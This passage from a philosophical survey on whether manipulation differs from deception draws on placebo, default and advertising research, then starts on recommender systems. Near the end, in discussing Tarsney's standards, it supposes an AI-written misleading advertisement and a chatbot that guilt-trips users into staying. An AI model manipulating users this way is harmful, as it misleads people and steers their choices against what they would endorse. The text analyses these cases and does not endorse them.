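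Bělohrad might still say that a mother who exaggerates her hurt is at least trying to deceive, but that would not cover a teenager who openly nags for a new phone and has no need to pretend.

Reclassifying these cases as coercion has strange results. People are not normally to blame for what others coerce them into, so anyone accused of adultery could escape blame by proving that the other person had openly seduced them. Cohen also considers the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there, and Cohen infers from the companies' continued spending that the tactic works. Even if it does, nobody would say that the companies coerce doctors by having someone pleasant give them attention.

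Cohen also argues that a person can hide an intention without deceiving anyone. For example, a shopper does not deceive a vendor by not telling him why she is buying something. Following Carson, Cohen holds that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it. He argues that people have no general duty to reveal their intentions, because such a duty would leave them without privacy.

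Cohen supports this with a case he calls Stroke. Isaac has largely recovered from a stroke, but his slight remaining disability makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole is about to buy a shelf when she remembers that he used to be proud of his carpentry and that he is fond of her. She goes to his door instead and tells him she needs a shelf. Before she can finish, he suggests going to take measurements. Isaac believes she came because she needed his help, when her aim was to help him. Cohen says Nicole manipulates Isaac but does not deceive him, since what she told him was true and neighbours do not expect to know all of each other's motives.

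Stroke is a less convincing example than the guilt trip. Like Nicole, Kant's man with the packed bag says nothing false, yet he deceives the thief. On the traditional definition, Nicole deceives Isaac if she intends to give him a false belief. Cohen writes that she did intend this, and her plan seems to depend on it, since Isaac would take less pride in the work if he knew that she had asked out of kindness. Cohen can deny that she deceives him only by adding that deception must also break an expectation of openness.

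Bělohrad's conclusion fails whichever definition is right. His claim covers all manipulation, so the daughter who understands her mother perfectly well is a counterexample, unless one insists that her mother is not manipulating her.

### Experiments that disclose the influence

Experiments can test whether an influence still works when it is transparent, meaning that the target knows its method and aim while it operates. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues studied advance directives, documents in which people record what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Participants completed a hypothetical directive with one option preselected as the default. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose. They told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced choices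 in both groups.

Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found much the same with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). In their laboratory experiment, a default amount raised contributions to climate protection. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect. The experiment could have missed a small difference, but disclosure clearly did not cancel the effect.

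Other studies have found similar results. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar reported in 2016 that disclosing a default did little to weaken its effect, and that getting people to spell out their own preferences weakened it more. In 2019 Yavor Paunov, Michaela Wänke and Tobias Vogel found that explaining how a default works can even make people more likely to keep it.

These results show that defaults can work without secrecy, but not that people who keep a disclosed default approve of its influence. Someone may know that a default is influencing her but not know what she would have chosen without it, so she cannot correct for the influence. Steffel and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because spelling out a preference gives a person something to compare the default with.

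Other people may have no firm preference for the default to override. In 2013, Scott Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients real advance directives. When comfort-oriented care was the default, 77% chose it, compared with 61% when there was no default and 43% when life-extending care was the default. The researchers suggested that many patients may not have deep-seated preferences about such care.

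Disclosure may also change how a default works. Telling people that someone chose a default to protect the climate could make it more like advice, which they can assess and accept. The same number of people might then keep the default, but for better reasons, so an unchanged average doesn't show that people are still choosing in the same way.

The experiments also do not excuse influencers who fail to disclose what they are doing. A campaign cannot justify hiding a pre-ticked weekly donation box by saying that some donors would have left it ticked anyway. The disclosed defaults in the experiments also served purposes that many people support, so it would be risky to assume the same result for a box labelled "we ticked this because many donors will not notice".

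The findings are a problem for the hidden-influence account, but they don't refute it. Suppose two people keep the same default because they are reluctant to make a decision, and only one of them knows that defaults have this effect. The account implies that only the person who didn't know can have been manipulated, although the default exploited the same weakness in both. Susser and colleagues could say this is correct, because the person who knew had a chance to resist. They could also say that the influence was still partly hidden from her, since she could know that defaults affect people in general without noticing the effect on herself.

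### Placebos that patients know about

Cohen gives the open-label placebo as an example of an influence that works even when the influencer is completely explicit. A doctor gives a patient a pill and explains that it has no active ingredient. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues tested such pills on 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. After three weeks, 59% of those who took them reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who received no pills. A larger trial by Anthony Lembo and colleagues in 2021 found that open-label placebos worked about as well as placebos given to patients who did not know whether their pills were real.

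The patients reported their own symptoms, and those in the open-label group knew they were getting something extra, so part of the difference may reflect how they answered the questions. Even so, the trials suggest that patients don't need a false belief about the pill for it to help.

Giving a placebo openly does not seem manipulative. Kaptchuk's team told patients that placebos had helped people with their condition in earlier studies, which gave them a reason to try the pills. A patient who takes one in the hope of feeling better shares the doctor's aim and knows the method. The pill may work through some process other than reasoning, but so does a sleeping tablet, and a doctor who prescribes one with a full explanation is not manipulating the patient. The daughter is a better example of someone who is manipulated despite knowing about the influence, because she does not share her mother's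 aim and did not agree to the method.

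## Causing false beliefs without saying anything false

Unlike a doctor who gives a placebo openly, a drug company may want its customers to believe something false, and it can make them believe it without saying anything untrue. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, imagines a company that knows people associate blue with calm, so it makes its tranquillisers blue. The blue pills outsell a rival's orange ones because people think they are stronger, although both contain the same drug.

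On the traditional definition, the company deceives its customers, because it sets out to give them a false belief and succeeds. Cohen argues that the company manipulates them into the false belief without deceiving them, because a pill has to be some colour and no colour is true or false. He thinks philosophers have wrongly counted many similar cases as deception.

### False information and impaired judgement

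In Cohen's view, deceiving someone is like giving a shopper the wrong prices. She adds them up correctly but still gets her bill wrong, because her judgement is working normally on false information. Manipulating someone into a false belief is like making the shopper add up the right prices badly.

He therefore defines deception as convincing someone of a falsehood, which is narrower than causing a false belief. When Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing in vampires, Andrew has caused a false belief without convincing Ben of anything. The drug company's customers do use their own judgement, but nobody has presented them with a falsehood.

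A person can convey a falsehood without stating it. Kant's man with the packed bag does this, because people take packing as a sign that someone is about to travel. So does a man who drinks a whole bottle of wine and says he has had a glass, because listeners will assume he had only one. Cohen's definition counts both as deception. The colour blue has no such agreed meaning, so choosing it conveys no message that could be false.

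In another of his examples, a homeowner has read that scent helps to sell things, so she makes her house smell of fresh pine, and buyers then value it above its market price. The buyers saw the house as it was, and whoever buys it can keep it smelling of pine. She would have deceived them if she had hidden a defect or answered a question falsely.

The homeowner and the drug company hide their reasons for choosing the scent and the colour, but Cohen does not count hiding a motive as deception in itself. A company that disclosed every choice that might sway its customers would also have to explain the pill's size, its name, the design of the box and the wording of the leaflet.

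It is less certain that these techniques work by changing beliefs. Someone may reach for the blue pills without thinking about their strength, and a buyer may offer more for a house because she enjoys being in it. The research Cohen cites on scent concerned sales in shops, not house prices. The belief about the pills may even be true. A 1996 review by Anton de Craen and colleagues, which Cohen cites for the association between blue and calm, concluded that colour seems to influence how well a drug works as well as what people expect of it. Cohen needs only some cases in which an influencer uses a bias to create a false belief. Such cases surely exist, but they may be less common than his examples suggest.

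### Misleading people with the truth

A doctor who wants a patient to misunderstand an operation can tell him the whole truth in so much detail that he can't follow it. Cohen thinks it would be absurd to call this deception, because everything the patient heard was true and he misunderstood only because he had too much to process. The case is less clear if the doctor mentions the one serious risk in passing, between two trivial ones. Patients expect doctors to emphasise what matters, so the doctor has arguably conveyed that the risk is minor, which is a falsehood even by Cohen's standard.

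Cohen's next case uses framing. Two neighbouring shops sell the same goods, and both charge about 3% more for paying by card, so an item might cost $100 in cash and $103 by card at either shop. The first shop advertises $100 with a surcharge for cards. The second advertises $103 with a discount for cash, because its owner expects most people to conclude, wrongly, that his shop is cheaper. Cohen argues that if the second owner is deceiving people, the first must be too, since both signs give the same information. He adds that if 95% of customers pay by card, the second sign is also the more natural way to state the price.

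Only the second owner chose his wording to mislead, so the argument that the signs must be either both deceptive or both not deceptive is weak. It is also unclear how many customers would make the mistake. Cohen takes the case from a 1980 article by Richard Thaler, but Thaler's point was that people mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge. A customer who is less annoyed at paying $103 by card at the second shop need not have any false belief. If she has none about the price, the owner has not deceived her by causing one, on any definition discussed so far. The dispute concerns only customers who come to think the second shop is cheaper.

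Cohen's third case is an advertisement that sets accurate information to a cheerful tune. People come to like the product because they associate it with the music, and then form favorable beliefs about it. He concludes from these cases that nobody can deceive without communicating a falsehood.

### Falsehoods that do not deceive

Cohen also thinks that a person can communicate a falsehood, get someone to believe it and still not have deceived them. Suppose a new colleague falsely says he once played football for his country. His listener finds this hard to believe, but she decides it must be true because she does not think he would risk a lie that anyone could expose by looking it up. He planned for her to reason this way. On Cohen's account, he has manipulated her without deceiving her, because she relied on her own mistaken judgment of how bold he was rather than on his word.

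This is the least convincing of his cases. People often trust a statement partly because they think the speaker would have too much to lose by lying, and the colleague's listener just reasons this way more deliberately than most. The colleague told her something he knew to be false, intending her to believe it, and she did, so denying that he deceived her would imply that some successful lies are not deceptive.

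Cohen is more persuasive about people who change details to get the main point across. Someone who survives an extraordinary series of accidents may find that nobody believes the exact story, so he changes a few details to make it credible. Cohen says this is not deception if the exact truth would have left the listeners with a false belief about what happened overall, and if they care about the overall story and not the details. He gives the real example of an official who wrote the minutes of the British War Cabinet during the Second World War. Ministers rambled, and one general often said China when he meant Russia, so the official wrote down what he judged they had meant.

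*Defining deceit* (Pruss, 2023) describes a similar predicament. Alice blames Bob for something terrible he did not do, and nobody can convince her that he is innocent, so Bob's friend can at best lead her to a less serious mistake. If the friend succeeds, he gives Alice a belief he knows is false, but he leaves her closer to the truth than she was.

### Evidence as the dividing line

Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, accepts that people can manipulate others into false beliefs without deceiving them, and argues that this is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he thinks Cohen's definition excludes clear cases of deception, and proposes defining deception by evidence instead of by communication. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, uses a similar condition. In her view, one person deceives another only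 if the deceiver provides evidence that the deceiver considers fake or insufficient, and the other person forms or keeps the belief based on that evidence.

Planted evidence shows why a definition based on evidence might be an improvement. Suppose a burglar leaves another man's glove at the scene of a crime. The detective does not take the glove as a message from anybody, so it is hard to say that the burglar communicated a falsehood. Yet the detective reasons well from misleading information, which is how Cohen says deception works. The burglar is therefore a deceiver according to Cohen's distinction between bad information and bad judgement, but not according to his requirement of a communicated falsehood. A definition based on evidence preserves the distinction without that requirement.

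Selected evidence can also mislead. AppBooster let developers mislead shoppers with reviews that were all sincere, by keeping dissatisfied users' complaints out of the app store. The shoppers reasoned sensibly from a biased sample. Deceptive Design's *Drawing a line between persuasion and manipulation* uses the term "indirect deception" for designs that mislead users without an outright lie, for example by leaving out relevant information. It estimates that most deceptive patterns are of this kind.

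Other online techniques work partly without evidence. In a Gresham College lecture, Chadwick (2022) explained that seeing a claim repeatedly makes it easier to process, which makes people more inclined to believe it. If one account posts the same claim fifty times, the last forty-nine posts give readers no new evidence, so any belief they add comes from a bias. If one person posts the claim once from each of fifty fake accounts, readers seem to have fifty independent sources, which is misleading evidence. On an evidence-based definition, using fake accounts deceives readers about how many people agree, while plain repetition only manipulates them. Chadwick lists fake accounts among the ways to exploit repetition, so one campaign may both deceive and manipulate.

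### The traditional definition defended

In 2024, the philosopher Vladimir Krstić went further than Fallis and rejected the argument used to create the new category. In the strongest version of that argument, an influencer who compromises the target's reasoning manipulates her without deceiving her, while one who gives her misleading evidence that justifies a false belief deceives her without manipulating her. Krstić holds that this gives no good reason to abandon the traditional view that intentionally causing a false belief is enough for deception.

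One reason to doubt the argument is that an influencer can give someone bad evidence and impair her judgement of it at the same time. A salesman does both when he hurries a customer through a misleading chart. The argument also needs a reason why impairing someone's judgement should stop an act from being deception. If two people deliberately lead a man to the same false belief, one with a forged letter and the other by exploiting his tiredness, he may feel equally deceived by both when he finds out.

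The traditional definition still has trouble with cases that involve neither misleading evidence nor poor judgement. In an example from Pruss, a student believes something that her teacher thinks is false. He asks questions that get her to infer a consequence of it, which he also thinks is false. He has deliberately led her to a false belief, but he does not seem to have deceived her. He supplied no evidence, her reasoning was sound, and the original mistake was hers. A defender of the traditional definition could answer that the teacher wants her to notice what her belief implies, and not to go on believing the conclusion.

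In *Bald-faced lying to institutions* (2024), Krstić accepts that some manipulation involves no deception. A bald-faced lie is one that everyone involved knows to be false. In an example from Carson, a student denies cheating to a dean who knows he cheated, because the dean will not punish anyone who does not confess. Krstić argues that people who tell genuine bald-faced lies to an institution aim to manipulate it, not to deceive anyone. This is compatible with his defence of the traditional definition, since the dean does not come to believe anything false.

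Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, had already argued that Cohen was wrong about both concepts. They discuss deception under uncertainty, as in poker, where players know that any signal may be a bluff. In such a situation, a deceiver doesn't have to add a false premise to the target's reasoning, but he must manipulate her response. Manipulation also doesn't always interfere with reasoning, since a manipulator can use the target's reasoning, as James did when he argued Jacques out of his belief in God. They conclude that deception of this kind is covert manipulation.

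### What each would say about the cash discount

Suppose a customer sees both signs and goes to the second shop because she now believes it is cheaper. Cohen says the owner has manipulated her without deceiving her. On the traditional definition that Krstić defends, the owner has deceived her if he intended her to form that belief, however badly she reasoned.

If Krstić and Saville's account extends to ordinary shopping, the owner has deceived the customer if she does not realise that he chose the wording to influence her. If she does realise this and the wording still works on her, he has only manipulated her. But covert manipulation is not always enough for deception, because a hidden influence, such as the empty reason given in the photocopier queue, need not cause a false belief.

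On an evidence-based definition like Fallis's, whether the owner has deceived the customer depends on what customers can infer from the word "discount". If shops that advertise discounts usually charge less, the word is a reasonable sign of low prices, so the owner has given her misleading evidence and deceived her. If she has already compared the two price lists and the second shop merely feels cheaper, she has learned nothing about prices from the word, and he has manipulated her without deceiving her.

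Most of the cues that mental shortcuts rely on are normally informative, so someone who fakes one gives misleading evidence and may be deceiving. Only influences that carry no information, such as the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, would then count as manipulating someone into a false belief without deceiving them. A drawback of this view is that whether someone is deceiving or manipulating may depend on facts that neither person knows, such as how often shops with discounts are cheaper.

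All these accounts assume that the owner knows what he is doing. A third shopkeeper might copy the sign only because shops that use it sell more. Krstić's *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) argues that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whatever the person intends. It would therefore count this shopkeeper as deceptive too, if shopkeepers keep using the sign because it sells more by misleading customers. The paper compares people with a species of firefly whose females imitate the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. The female does not intend to mislead, but her flash brings her food only because it misleads. Similarly, women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to enlarge their pupils and look attractive, but could not have known the modern explanation that large pupils suggest sexual arousal.

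The functional view does not require finding an intention behind every misleading design, which is useful for web pages selected by automated testing. It also implies that deception is very common. Krstić accepts that a middle-aged television presenter who wears make-up to look younger is being deceptive, even if he sees it only as part of the job.

### Whether every deception is manipulative

In 2018 Cohen was inclined to treat deception as one kind of manipulation, but by 2023 he had come to think that some deceptions are not manipulative. The simplest argument for this is that people can deceive unintentionally but cannot manipulate unintentionally. Some philosophers believe that unintentional deception is possible, but most reject this, so Cohen also offers two cases of people who speak falsely on purpose.

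Cohen discusses Larry, who makes up believable stories whenever anyone asks him a question. His listeners expect the truth, but Larry does not care whether they believe him or how they react. He just enjoys inventing things. Cohen says that Larry deceives people, because he knowingly tells them falsehoods when they are entitled to the truth, but does not manipulate them, because manipulation requires an intention to influence someone.

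The traditional definition of deception also requires an intention to cause a false belief, and Larry has no such aim. Cohen himself described deception in 2018 as the intentional act of convincing someone of a falsehood. If knowing that people will believe him is enough to make Larry a deceiver, it is unclear why knowing that he will influence them is not enough to make him a manipulator. Cohen answers that almost everything people do affects others, so such a weak sense of intention could not define manipulation. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to deception. The case works only for those who think that knowingly telling falsehoods to trusting listeners is deception whatever the speaker wants, and Cohen acknowledges that it relies on a particular view of deception.

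The grumpy man who pretends not to know the way to the market is a better example, because he wants the passer-by to believe him. Cohen argues that the man needs no insight into her mind. He compares a simple lie to turning someone's head away so that she cannot see, and suggests that a crude lie can feel closer to coercion than to manipulation. Someone who misleads without lying has to think harder about the target, because he must predict how she will interpret a hint. Cohen therefore thinks that hints and staged scenes are better models of manipulative deception than lies.

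The man pays more attention to the passer-by than this suggests. He expects that a truthful answer might lead to another question, so he gets rid of her by saying he has no idea. That takes a little psychological planning. The effort involved also doesn't depend on whether someone lies or misleads without lying. A fraudster may study a widow for weeks before lying to her. The grumpy man could have misled the passer-by without lying, and with no more thought, by holding a silent phone to his ear.

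Whether he manipulates her therefore depends on how much planning manipulation requires. Cohen admits that the case is not decisive, but it does show that people can agree on every detail of a deception and still disagree about whether it is manipulative.

### Separating beliefs from choices

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception and manipulation by their effects, because he wants standards for AI-generated statements that apply whether or not the systems have beliefs or intentions. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices.

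A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and had enough time to think about it. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or reaches the right answer. Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a car is the safest of its type, but would say 30% in semi-ideal conditions. An AI system writes an advertisement that mentions a safety award the car has won, but not that a rival won one from a more respected organisation. If the advertisement raises her estimate to 70%, it is deceptive even though every statement in it is true, because it moves her further from 30%. A warning that lowered her estimate to 5% would also be deceptive, because it would leave her 25 points from 30% instead of 20.

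For choices, Tarsney compares what the person does after reading the statement with what she would have done otherwise. The statement is manipulative if it leads her to an option she would consider worse under semi-ideal conditions.

If an AI system wrote the second shop's sign, this test could reverse Cohen's verdict. A customer who compared the price lists at leisure would see that neither shop is cheaper, so a sign that makes her think otherwise is deceptive. But if the shops are equally convenient, she has no reason to think the second is a worse place to shop, so the sign has not manipulated her. If it made her walk an extra ten minutes to pay the same prices, it would be both deceptive and manipulative. Cohen classifies an influence by how it works on the target's mind, while Tarsney classifies it by whether it changes a belief or a choice, and a single statement can easily change both.

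A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty about ending a conversation could be manipulative on this test without being deceptive. The user may not believe anything false, but she stays longer than she would think sensible on reflection. Tarsney also doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, since advertisements and political messages can influence people who know their purpose.

Tarsney also rejects definitions based on whether the influence bypassed the person's deliberation. He sees no harm in people accepting advice from a very reliable system without thinking it over, if they would endorse the advice on reflection. By the same reasoning, a system that says something false through an honest error can count as deceptive. It would be strange to say this of a person, but Tarsney thinks AI systems should meet stricter standards than people, partly because they can mislead on a much larger scale.

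In principle, researchers could test a system for both faults by recording what people believe and choose before reading the system's statements, after reading them, and again after examining the evidence thoroughly. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, so he suggests training other AI systems to do much of the checking.

The test would miss biases that persist despite information and reflection. Semi-ideal conditions would expose the mistake people made in Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets. But defaults still influence people who know about them, and someone might study all her options for a week and still prefer the one an influencer had selected for her. A statement that exploited this bias would move her towards a choice she endorses, so the test would not count it as manipulative. Tarsney could catch such cases by asking what she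 would choose if she reasoned perfectly, but somebody would then have to decide what perfect reasoning recommends. He does not want the developers or regulators of AI systems to make that decision for everyone else.

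## Changing what a person wants

An influencer can also change what someone wants without changing her beliefs. The basic argument against calling this deception is that deception requires a false belief, and a desire cannot be true or false. Giving someone a desire therefore does not in itself deceive her, however harmful the desire may be.

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a case that helps explain why desires cannot be false. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong, as a belief can be. If the man's own list says "butter", he has bought the wrong thing, but his list, like a desire, is not a false report of what he bought.

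Some philosophers reply that wanting something partly means seeing it as good, so a desire for something worthless misrepresents it. But a smoker can crave a cigarette while firmly believing that it will do her no good. If someone else caused that craving, it is hard to say what false belief they gave her. Her desire may still fall short of Noggle's ideal, because it does not match what she believes she has reason to do.

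The argument does not apply to every influencer who changes a desire, because many desires depend on beliefs. Customers who want the blue tranquillisers in Cohen's example because they think they are stronger would lose interest if they learned otherwise. The company changed what they wanted by changing what they believed, so the dispute over whether it deceived them is unchanged.

### Values, derived desires and attention

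Suppose a casino wants a keen chess player to spend her evenings at its slot machines. It could deceive her by saying that the machines pay out more than they take in. If she needs money, she will then want to play, but this desire depends on a false belief about the odds and should disappear when she learns the truth.

If she already enjoys slot machines a little, the casino could instead send her a reminder on a Friday evening when she is tired. The reminder makes her existing desire stronger for an hour, without giving her new information or a new taste, and present bias may lead her to act on it. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a similar case in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*. Pat has resolved not to sleep with Sam for a month, to get some perspective on their relationship, but Sam flirts until Pat gives in. Cave says Sam has amplified a desire Pat already had, without changing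 Pat's motives.

The casino could also get the chess player to enjoy the machines for their own sake, so that she would keep playing even if she knew the odds and had plenty of time to think. That would change one of her basic values, and it is the clearest case of changing what someone wants without deceiving her.

One way to tell a basic value from a derived desire is to ask whether the person would still have it after learning all the relevant facts. This test is hard to apply because values and beliefs tend to change together. A woman who comes to enjoy slot machines may also come to believe that she is lucky, and that belief may keep her playing.

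### Changing desires without giving reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cave distinguishes a person's conscious concerns from motives she is not aware of, and defines motive manipulation as influence that works by engaging the unconscious motives. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* gives an example that fits this definition. Maya gets her news from social media sites that have built a psychological profile of her. They show her stories and advertisements that play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she does not need. She can give a reason for each purchase, but fear is her real motive.

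Maya is probably wrong about why she is shopping. That alone doesn't show that anyone has deceived her, because the sites' influence depends only on her being unaware of her motive, not on her having a false belief about it. Aylsworth describes the stories as deceptive, but accurate stories about burglaries could cause the same fear.

Conditioning changes what a person wants by linking feelings of desire to something new. Cave discusses a scene from Neil Strauss's book *The Game*, in which the pickup artist Ross Jeffries asks an uninterested waitress questions that bring back past feelings of attraction. He links these feelings to certain gestures, touches and objects, then uses those cues to attach the feelings to himself. The book is poor evidence that this works, but the scene shows what Cave objects to, which is that Jeffries gives the waitress no reason to want him, even a false one.

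Cave says that an influencer bypasses someone's rationality if he changes her motives in a way that prevents her from changing them in response to reasons, real or apparent. By this definition, a man who makes a woman want him by pretending to be rich has not bypassed her rationality, because his lie gives her an apparent reason. Deceiving someone and bypassing her reason are therefore different ways to produce the same desire. Barton (2017), in *Seduction, Rationality, and Willpower*, objects that no mental capacities are rational in themselves. If Barton is right, it is hard to say which capacities Jeffries bypassed.

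Repetition can also make people like something. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some of them many times. People generally rated items more favourably the more often they had seen them. Repetition can work through beliefs as well. Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), complains that a steak sauce commercial ruined his taste for hamburgers, yet he usually buys the sauce because he assumes that anything advertised so often must be good. The economist Philip Nelson defended that assumption, arguing that it doesn't pay to advertise a bad product heavily.

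Habit changes what a person wants more slowly. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines a child who has no interest in chess but plays because an adult gives him sweets for it. As long as the sweets are his only reason to play, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will in time discover the skill and imagination that chess demands and want to play well for the sake of the game. A casino uses much the same method when it gives new customers free credit.

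### Advertising as a test case

In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith accused advertisers of creating the desires that their clients then satisfied. He compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots. If producers create the wants they satisfy, people's purchases are weaker evidence that the products make them better off. Friedrich Hayek replied that people also learn from their culture to want music, art and knowledge, and that if only innate desires counted as a person's own, she would have little more than the desires for food, shelter and sex.

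Arrington agreed with Hayek that a desire's origin does not determine whether it is the person's own. He relied instead on Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. A kleptomaniac who wants to be rid of the urge to steal does not accept that urge as his own. Arrington felt much the same about his desire for the steak sauce, but thought he fully accepted most of the desires he got from advertising. His evidence was that he often bought the same product again without regret.

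Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), answers that persuasive advertising removes the possibility of making a decision. Arrington's example was a hair dye commercial that made him want to look young again. Crisp imagines a version in which a man uses the dye and then appears in a position of authority, surrounded by admirers. A viewer may say he is buying the dye to look younger when the advertisement has appealed to unconscious desires for power and sex, which he can't weigh because he doesn't know about them. Crisp adds that many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A desire produced this way conflicts with that second-order desire, even if they never regret the purchase.

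They also disagreed about what it takes to control someone. Arrington argued that an advertiser controls a customer only if the advertiser intends to supply every condition for the purchase that is not already met. Most advertisers rely on desires that people already have, such as wanting to look young, and attach them to a product. Crisp replied that this standard is too strict. An evil genius who uses mind control to make someone dance a jig has surely manipulated him, even if the method relies on a desire the dancer already had. That seems right, but Arrington's distinction still matters for the chess player. An advertisement that tells a gambler about a new casino changes which machine he plays, while one that gives the chess player a love of gambling changes what she cares about.

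How often advertising does either is a factual question, and both philosophers relied on bad evidence. Each cited a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold much more ice cream after flashing messages on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Aylsworth points out that the study was a hoax and that nobody has replicated it. Cave notes that later research on subliminal messages has had mixed results.

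Evidence suggests that ordinary advertising has modest effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips reviewed a large body of research in 1997 and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. In 2021 Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman studied 288 brands and found that television advertising affected sales much less than earlier studies had reported. For more than 80% of the brands, additional advertising cost more than it earned. After the United States took cigarette commercials off television and radio in 1971, cigarette sales reached new records, although the companies had moved their advertising to print and billboards. John Waide cites a history of advertising for this in an essay reprinted alongside Vaidya's *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*.

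These findings count against the idea that a typical commercial can implant a desire. They are less informative about Galbraith's larger worry, because researchers cannot compare a society that has had decades of advertising with the same society without it. Sales figures also don't show whether people want something new or have only switched brands.

### Judging a change of values

Education and friendship change what people want too, so a change of values is not manipulative just because someone else caused it. Suppose the chess player values an evening of chess at 10 and an evening at the slot machines at 1, and always does whatever she values more. Without telling her anything false, the casino then changes her values to 2 for chess and 12 for slot machines. The table shows what an evening is worth with and without the casino's influence.

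| Values used to judge the evening | Without the influence (chess) | With the influence (slot machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier values | 10 | 1 |
| Her later values | 2 | 12 |
| The values she holds at the time | 10 | 12 |

The change lowers the value of her evenings from 10 to 1 by her earlier values, but raises it from 2 to 12 by her later ones. Judging each period by the values she holds at the time also favours the change, but only if the 10 from before can be compared with the 12 from after. The casino could raise the 12 just by making her crave gambling more intensely, whether or not she enjoyed it more.

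Judging an influence by the values a person held beforehand protects people from casinos, but it would also rule out a good deal of growing up. A teenager who cares only about football would have to avoid any teacher who might interest him in something else. Judging by the values a person holds afterwards is too permissive, because a sufficiently thorough influencer can always pass the test by creating the approval along with the desire.

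People face this problem even when nobody is manipulating them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that having a first child can change what a person cares about most, in ways she cannot fully imagine beforehand. She may lose her present values, and she does not yet have those of a parent. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by basing the choice on whether she wants to discover what her new life would be like. The casino made that choice for the chess player.

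We cannot tell from the numbers alone what is wrong with the casino's influence. Imagine a gambler who values slot machines at 10 and chess at 1, joins a chess club, and comes to value them at 2 and 12. His table would contain the same figures, but few people would object to the club's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about its own mathematical examples, where telling a different story about the same numbers can make an influence look desirable instead of sinister.

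Frankfurt's second-order desires offer another standard. If the chess player hates her new craving and wishes she could lose it, she is like the kleptomaniac, and this counts against the casino even though she keeps playing. But an influencer can also change second-order desires, as the neuroscientists did with the chip in Jones's brain. Aylsworth reports a similar worry from Richard Lippke, who argued in 1989 that advertising encourages people to accept a whole consumer way of life. If he is right, we should expect them to approve of wanting particular products.

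Aylsworth prefers to judge a desire by how the person acquired it, using a standard John Christman proposed in 1991. A desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her ability to reflect on the process must also be unimpaired, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Aylsworth's example is Samantha, who has tried everything to quit smoking and asks a hypnotist for help. He succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear. This bypasses her reason, but she may well accept the method, whereas Maya would object if she saw how the sites had used her fears. Aylsworth thinks most manipulative advertising fails this test, since few people would agree to acquire a desire just so that someone else could profit from it.

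It matters when the person reflects. The chess player would surely have resisted before the casino changed her, but now she may be grateful. Christman's requirement that nothing impair her reflection helps only if the casino damaged her judgement as well as changing her tastes. The standard seems to work best when applied from before the change. That gives her earlier values some authority again, but less than if the result itself had to satisfy them. The teenager who cares only about football doesn't have to want to love poetry, as long as he is willing to listen to a teacher who might make him love it.

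In 2015 Jason Hanna proposed judging the means of influence by their effect on the target's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that manipulation, or at least some types of it, uses non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". A teacher whose enthusiasm helps pupils notice what is good in a poem does not manipulate them, because they think better as a result. The casino manipulates the chess player if she now overlooks what she loses by gambling. But if she reasons as well as ever and just likes different things, the casino manipulates her by Hanna's test only if valuing slot machines so highly is itself a mistake, and judging that requires a way to tell which tastes are mistaken.

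Cave avoids ranking tastes. He holds that people should not undermine one another's capacity to reflect on their motives and to keep or change them as a result. Most education and friendship passes this test because it works by giving people reasons. Most courtship also passes, even when a suitor hides his faults and pretends to enjoy boring stories, because the pretence still gives the other person apparent reasons to like him. Cave's principle therefore does not rule out seduction by deception, which he considers wrong for other reasons. He also admits that it doesn't explain what is wrong with Sam's seduction of Pat, and suggests that such cases may need several explanations.

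Arrington distinguishes teaching from brainwashing in a similar way. A brainwasher tries to arrange everything needed to produce a belief, while a teacher lets the outcome depend partly on the student's interests. The same distinction applies to MacIntyre's example, where sweets get the child to the chessboard, but he can still decide that chess is dull and stop when the sweets run out. A casino that designed its machines to keep a gambler playing whatever he thought of them would leave much less to his judgement.

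### Preference change by recommender systems

The designers of a recommender system cannot leave these questions open, because they have to tell the system what to maximise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how much depends on that choice. In their model, a system acts in a series of steps and tries to maximise the total of

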